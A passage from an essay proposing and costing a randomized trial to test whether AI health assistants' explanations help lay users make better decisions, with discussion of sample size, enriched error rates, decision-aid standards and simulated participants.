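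For such a decision he would also need to work out how much he minds the scar. Liu and colleagues' assistant for men with prostate cancer asks what matters to them, but its small pilot did not examine their choices. The other experiments did not need this step, because people's values don't affect the answer to questions such as which car has more cargo space for its length.

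## How to test an explanation meant for lay users

Researchers who develop explanations for AI systems rarely test those explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) states its main result in its title, and cites an earlier review that found no empirical testing in any of 23 papers from a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Many of the experiments that do involve people have too few participants or measure only how participants feel.

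This proposed trial combines features of the experiments and decision aid trials described above, none of which used the whole design. In the first part, participants read 20 short descriptions of symptoms and decide whether each person should see a doctor this week. A panel of doctors has agreed on the right answers. In the second part, participants imagine having a harmless mole and decide whether to have it removed, a choice that depends on what they value.

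### Three groups and one set of answers

A computer assigns each participant at random to one of three groups.

| Group | What participants see |
|---|---|
| No AI | The case and a general health page |
| Answer alone | The case, the page and the assistant's answer |
| Answer with explanation | The case, the page, the answer and the assistant's reasons |

Only the difference between users who see the assistant's answer alone and users who also see an explanation isolates the explanation's effect. Comparing them with a group that has no AI shows whether the assistant is worth using at all.

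Everyone gets the same health page because reasons seem to affect people more when they have no other information. Without the page, the second part would also be too easy to pass. People can't learn any facts from "I would have it removed" alone, so almost any explanation would raise their knowledge scores.

The two AI groups must see identical answers, so researchers should collect full replies from the assistant and remove the reasons before showing them to the answer-alone group. If they asked for short answers separately, the model might give different ones, as GPT-4 did when it advised radiologists in different formats. Both groups should also be told that the researchers set the length of the replies, since people may distrust an assistant that seems curt. A fourth group could see general facts of the same length as the reasons, as a placebo.

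Participants should earn a bonus of 25 cents for each right decision in the first part. Palod and colleagues paid the same bonus because people with nothing at stake may accept or reject every answer without reading the reasons. Before showing the AI's answer to each problem, they also asked participants how familiar the problem was. Reasons for and against the answer helped most when people doubted they could solve the problem, while the model's reasoning helped most when the problem was familiar. A trial for lay users should ask a similar question, because an explanation that helps only people who half know the answer would fail many of its intended readers.

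Guo and colleagues advise running a pilot without explanations before the full trial. If people who see only the AI's answer already make nearly all the right decisions, the trial needs harder cases.

### What to measure

For the 20 checkable cases, the outcomes are:

- accuracy
- the share of right answers that people accept
- the share of wrong answers that people reject
- confidence in each decision, from 0 to 100

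The confidence scale uses the same units as accuracy, so researchers can measure calibration directly. They should report confidence separately for right and wrong decisions.

Researchers should name one main outcome in advance. With four independent outcomes and no real effect, there is nearly a one in five chance that at least one will look statistically significant. A good choice is how often users reject the assistant's wrong answers, because an explanation can raise overall accuracy just by making people agree more often with an assistant that is usually right.

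The decision about the mole needs different outcomes, because neither choice is wrong in itself.

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Ten questions with right answers |
| Accurate risk perception | "Out of 100 people, how many get an infection?", within a margin set in advance |
| Agreement between values and choice | Ratings of how much a scar, the cost and the mole itself would bother the person, compared with their choice |
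| Decisional conflict (secondary) | The standard questionnaire |

Doctors and patients should write the knowledge questions before anyone sees the assistant's replies, or the questions may favour what the replies mention. Participants should rate their values before and after reading. An explanation may help someone realize that they do mind scars, but it may also lead them to mind less. If most people's ratings move towards the assistant's recommendation, whatever they cared about at first, the explanation is probably steering them.

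Two weeks later, everyone takes the knowledge test again, without the assistant or the health page. Someone can do well on the first test by remembering a sentence from a minute ago, but a patient may need the facts at an appointment next month. Smith and colleagues also waited two weeks in their trial of the bowel screening aid.

### How many people it needs

Suppose people reject 50% of wrong answers when they see the answer alone, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 40% with an explanation. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. These choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

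judgments per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385

If each participant judges two wrong answers, the two judgments are not independent, because a trusting person will tend to accept both. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the researchers have to multiply the number of judgments they need by 1 + (2 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.2. Each group then needs 462 judgments, which takes 231 people, or 693 people across all three groups.

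Showing each person more wrong answers reduces the number of people, but it also makes the session longer or the assistant less realistic.

| Wrong answers per person | People per group | Cases per person if 10% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 231 | 20 |
| 4 | 154 | 40 |
| 8 | 116 | 80 |

Few people would read 80 cases carefully, so two wrong answers in 20 cases is a reasonable compromise.

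The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption to check in the pilot, and it may be too cautious. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 94 people judged whether two photographs showed the same face, with help from an AI that was right about 93% of the time. A rough calculation from the study's results gives a correlation below 0.1, but it includes all the face pairs, not only those the AI got wrong.

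A bigger problem is that cases can differ more than people do. In the same experiment, the variance between face pairs was 1.42, against 0.34 between people. If everyone saw the same two wrong answers, the results might depend more on those two cases than on the explanations. The researchers should draw each person's wrong answers at random from a pool of at least 40, and use a statistical model that allows for differences between cases as well as people. The simple formula ignores differences between cases, so 231 is closer to a minimum than to a comfortable number.

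Most studies recruit small groups. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) planned for about 53 people per group, enough to detect a medium-sized effect. Palod and colleagues had 25 per group, each judging four wrong answers. If one person's judgments have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, a study of that size could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 25 percentage points.

Even 231 people per group may be too few. Reasons increased acceptance of wrong answers by almost 5 percentage points in the experiment by Kim and colleagues and by 6.5 points among lay people in the skin study. The proposed trial would detect a 5-point change less than a third of the time. It would need about 940 people per group to detect a fall from 50% to 45% with the usual 80% power. The larger trial is worth paying for if millions of people will read the explanations.

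### Including enough wrong answers

If an assistant is right 98% of the time, most participants who are each given 20 random cases would have no error to catch. Palod and colleagues point out that all explanations seem to work well when an AI is nearly perfect, because people who trust every answer are almost always right.

The solution is an enriched sample, which contains more errors than people would normally see. To find 40 real errors, the researchers would have to give this assistant about 2,000 cases. They could instead invent wrong answers and prompt the assistant to justify them, but users may find flaws in those explanations easier or harder to spot than flaws in explanations of its real mistakes.

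Enriching a trial with wrong AI answers can change how people behave. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024), people looked for a T among similar shapes while a simulated AI drew a box around its suggestion. Sometimes the image had no T and the box surrounded another shape, an error that was easy to notice. People missed this error more often when the AI was right 95% of the time than when it was right 50% of the time, though a follow-up experiment found only a non-significant trend in the same direction. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people made diagrams with an AI that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and those who saw more errors used it less. An enriched trial will therefore probably underestimate how often people follow wrong answers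 in ordinary use.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* makes the usual defence of enrichment. It accepts that extra cancers may make radiologists more vigilant, but argues that comparisons between groups remain valid because all the groups saw the same mix. That holds for the mix tested, but an explanation might have a larger effect on people who have stopped expecting errors. Researchers could check by showing some participants a 10% error rate and others a 30% error rate. If the explanation has about the same effect at both rates, it is safer to assume a similar effect at 2%.

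After the trial, the researchers should reweight the results to the assistant's real error rate, using the accuracy formula given earlier. Suppose the explanation makes people accept 4 more of every 100 right answers but also 10 more of every 100 wrong ones. If half the answers in the trial were wrong, accuracy would fall by 3 points. If the assistant's real error rate were 2%, the same behaviour would raise accuracy by 3.7 points, so without reweighting the researchers would wrongly conclude that the explanation lowers accuracy in real use.

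Reweighting has worked well for testing AI systems on their own. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* found that a reweighted set of mammograms with extra cancers gave results similar to those from a full screening population. But an AI system reads each mammogram the same way regardless of how many cancers came before it, and a person may not. Reweighting the results of a test on people corrects for the number of errors they saw, but not for how those errors may have changed their responses.

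Participants should know that some of the assistant's answers are wrong. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the researchers told radiologists that about half the cases were malignant, so that wrong expectations about that rate would not skew their judgments. For lay people, it seems enough to say that the set includes extra mistakes, without saying how many. This warning may make them more careful than usual, but without it, showing people false health advice would be harder to justify.

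At the end of the first session, the researchers should show each participant which answers were wrong and why, because false advice can have lasting effects. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted samples by their proportions of dark and light cells, and an AI consistently gave wrong advice about one type. In a later phase, participants misclassified that type 24% of the time if they had used the AI without a warning, 15% if they had received a warning, and 6% if they had worked unassisted.

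This debriefing need not bias the delayed knowledge test, because that test covers only the mole decision, and the replies about the mole contain no deliberate errors. The researchers could add one or two questions on the corrected advice to check whether the debriefing worked.

### Reading the results

| Effect of the explanation, compared with the answer alone | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| People accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones | They can tell good answers from bad ones better |
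| People accept more right answers and more wrong ones | They defer more, which helps if the assistant is good enough |
| People accept fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones | They are more sceptical, which helps if errors are common or costly |
| Confidence rises but accuracy does not | The explanation reassures people without improving their decisions |
| Knowledge rises but decisional conflict stays the same | People learned something, and the choice may simply be hard |
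| Decisional conflict falls but knowledge stays the same | People feel better informed than they are |

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. This is close to the fourth pattern, though participants were predicting a model's behaviour rather than making their own decisions.

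Higher confidence with the same accuracy can still be an improvement if people were underconfident before. The researchers should also compare how much confidence rose on right and wrong decisions. A rise only on right decisions would help people know when to act and when to get a second opinion, but an equal rise on wrong ones could stop someone from calling a doctor.

If a trial shows no change in accuracy, it may have been too small to detect one. With 231 people per group, even if both groups rejected wrong answers at the same rate, the true difference could still be as large as about 7 points in either direction. The researchers should report this range rather than write that the explanation "had no effect".

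A large improvement also needs checking, because the explanation might have helped only by hinting at which answer is more common. Suppose 60% of the people in the cases should see a doctor. Anyone who always answers "yes" would be right 60% of the time. If the answer-alone group does worse than that, Guo and colleagues would call the task badly designed, because telling people the 60% figure could improve their decisions.

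### What the trial would cost and miss

*Explanation Navigator* paid people $24.40 an hour. If the two parts take 45 minutes and the delayed test takes 10, paying 693 people at that rate would cost about $15,500. Bonuses of 25 cents each could add up to $3,500. The researchers would also need to recruit extra people to replace those who drop out before the delayed test.

Doctors' time may be the larger expense. If two doctors each spend one minute on 2,000 cases, they need about 67 hours in total, not counting time to discuss disagreements. The researchers should publish the cases and questions so that others can repeat the trial when the company replaces the model.

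Online recruitment would miss many of the people who most need clear explanations. *Prioritizing Equity in Design and Implementation of Consumer-Facing Digital Resources* (Smith, 2026) cites a finding that only 11% of the decision aids in a Cochrane review were made for or tested with socially disadvantaged people. Researchers should set quotas for education and health literacy, and recruit some participants through clinics or community groups. This would cost more, but without it an average gain could hide a loss among people who read less easily.

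The trial would be limited, like most earlier experiments, because participants would read fixed replies and would not be deciding about a real illness of their own. It also couldn't show whether people make the appointment they choose on screen, whether they are healthier a year later, or what happens after they have used the same assistant for months. Researchers would need a longer trial with real patients to find out, and should probably run it only on explanations that have done well in the cheaper trial.

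### Checks that need no participants

A developer can reject some explanations before recruiting participants. For example, when the best choice depends on the user's values, the developer can check whether the advice changes when those values change.

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested how GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 respond to patients' stated preferences. The models advised on two patients, one having chemotherapy and one with chest discomfort. Each patient's description ended either with one of 12 preference statements, such as that the patient cared more about quality of life than length of life, or with no stated preference. The models rated their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

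All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift (Basu also gives 3% to 7%, which doesn't fit these numbers). Where Basu could say in advance which way the advice should move, Gemini's advice moved that way in 62.5% of cases and DeepSeek's in all of them. When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2's ratings averaged 3.5, while Claude's and Gemini's averaged 2.0. The same patient might therefore get more aggressive advice from one assistant than from another before saying what matters to them.

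A small shift in the advice isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone with chest pain may need urgent care even if they prefer natural remedies, and Basu did not establish how far the advice should have shifted. With only two patients and one run per condition, the differences between models are unreliable. The models were also advising clinicians, not patients. Newer models may do better.

The method is still useful because it takes little effort. A developer could ask about the harmless mole many times, sometimes adding "I would hate a scar" and sometimes "it keeps catching on my collar". If the recommendation stays the same and only the reasons change to mention the user's wishes, the explanation falsely suggests that those wishes affected the recommendation. Basu found that asking GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values first did not make its advice more responsive to them. Asking it to score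 each option against those values seemed to help slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

The International Patient Decision Aid Standards provide a second check. The latest version, which 202 people from 26 countries voted on, has seven qualifying criteria that define a decision aid, ten essential criteria meant to prevent biased decisions, and 54 optional criteria (Volk, Lewis and colleagues, 2026, *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)*).

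A reply about the mole would qualify only if the assistant described the condition, stated the decision to be made and specified who the information is for. The assistant would also have to list the options, including leaving the mole alone, with the benefits and harms of each, and either ask what matters most to the user or describe what living with each outcome is like. A good assistant could do all this in one reply.

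Three of the essential criteria apply only to screening tests. The other seven are harder for an assistant to meet.

| Essential criterion | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Best available evidence | Experts check a sample of replies |
| Balanced benefits and harms | The reply does not push one option |
| Complete citations | The reply links to its evidence, and the links are correct |
| Production date | The reply gives its own date |
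| Involvement of users in development | The company describes how it consulted them |
| Source of funding | The company states it prominently |
| Update policy | The company says when the model or its sources will change |

The balance criterion conflicts with how assistants usually work, because Stacey and colleagues include "non-directive" among its examples. A reply that recommends removal would fail the criterion even if every fact were true. For preference-sensitive decisions, that seems a good reason for the assistant to ask about the user's values before recommending anything. The criterion makes less sense in an emergency, when the assistant should tell the user what to do.

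Existing patient decision aids don't always meet quality standards. *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health* found that 24 of 51 aids met all seven essential criteria. Nearly all presented benefits and harms in a balanced way, but a third did not state an update policy.

An explanation can meet every essential criterion on the checklist without evidence that it works, because evidence that an aid improves people's knowledge, or the match between their values and their choice, is only an optional criterion. Describing the uncertainty around a probability used to be essential but is now optional too. Because an assistant's replies vary, a developer should apply the checklist to perhaps 100 replies to differently worded questions and report how many meet each criterion.

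### Simulated users as a cheaper substitute

A developer could also use language models as simulated participants, which cost little and can read thousands of explanations overnight. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), simulated users with profiles based on people's backgrounds and writing styles rated assistants, and their ratings correlated at about 0.7 with human judgments for both maths tutoring and document writing. That may be good enough to compare assistants, but people's ratings of an explanation are often a poor guide to whether it helps them.

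The evidence for using models in place of people is much worse for reliance itself. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) uses an experiment in which 50 people read the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up, and compares them with several open models given the same choice. On college maths questions where the AI sounded unsure, people relied on it 15% of the time and one model did so 83% of the time. Another model never relied on the AI. The most accurate model in the main comparison missed the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points, more than twice the 10-point effect that the proposed trial is designed to detect.

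Results can also depend on which model plays the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a customer service assistant on tasks such as returning an order. The assistant succeeded 67% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 76% when Sonnet 4.5 did. The simulated customers were also more polite than real ones and asked more questions. Results with simulated customers differed from results with real ones by an average of 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulation could therefore represent some groups much less well than others, as online recruitment does.

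In the experiment on predicting GPT-4's behaviour, a language model's yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Most of the models in these studies are old, and stronger ones may imitate people better. But a stronger model also has more medical knowledge, which could make it worse at simulating someone who doesn't know that a sudden headache is a warning sign. A simulated trial can't replace a human one until researchers have compared current models with people on decisions like these.

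Simulated users could still help developers find faults before the trial. *DischargeBench* (2026) uses simulated patients with different levels of education, health literacy and memory to test assistants that explain what to do after leaving hospital. Two emergency physicians talked to 48 of these patients and rated how realistic they were. A developer could use similar patients to find replies that contradict themselves, use unexplained medical terms or omit a needed question about a symptom, and fix them before paying human readers.
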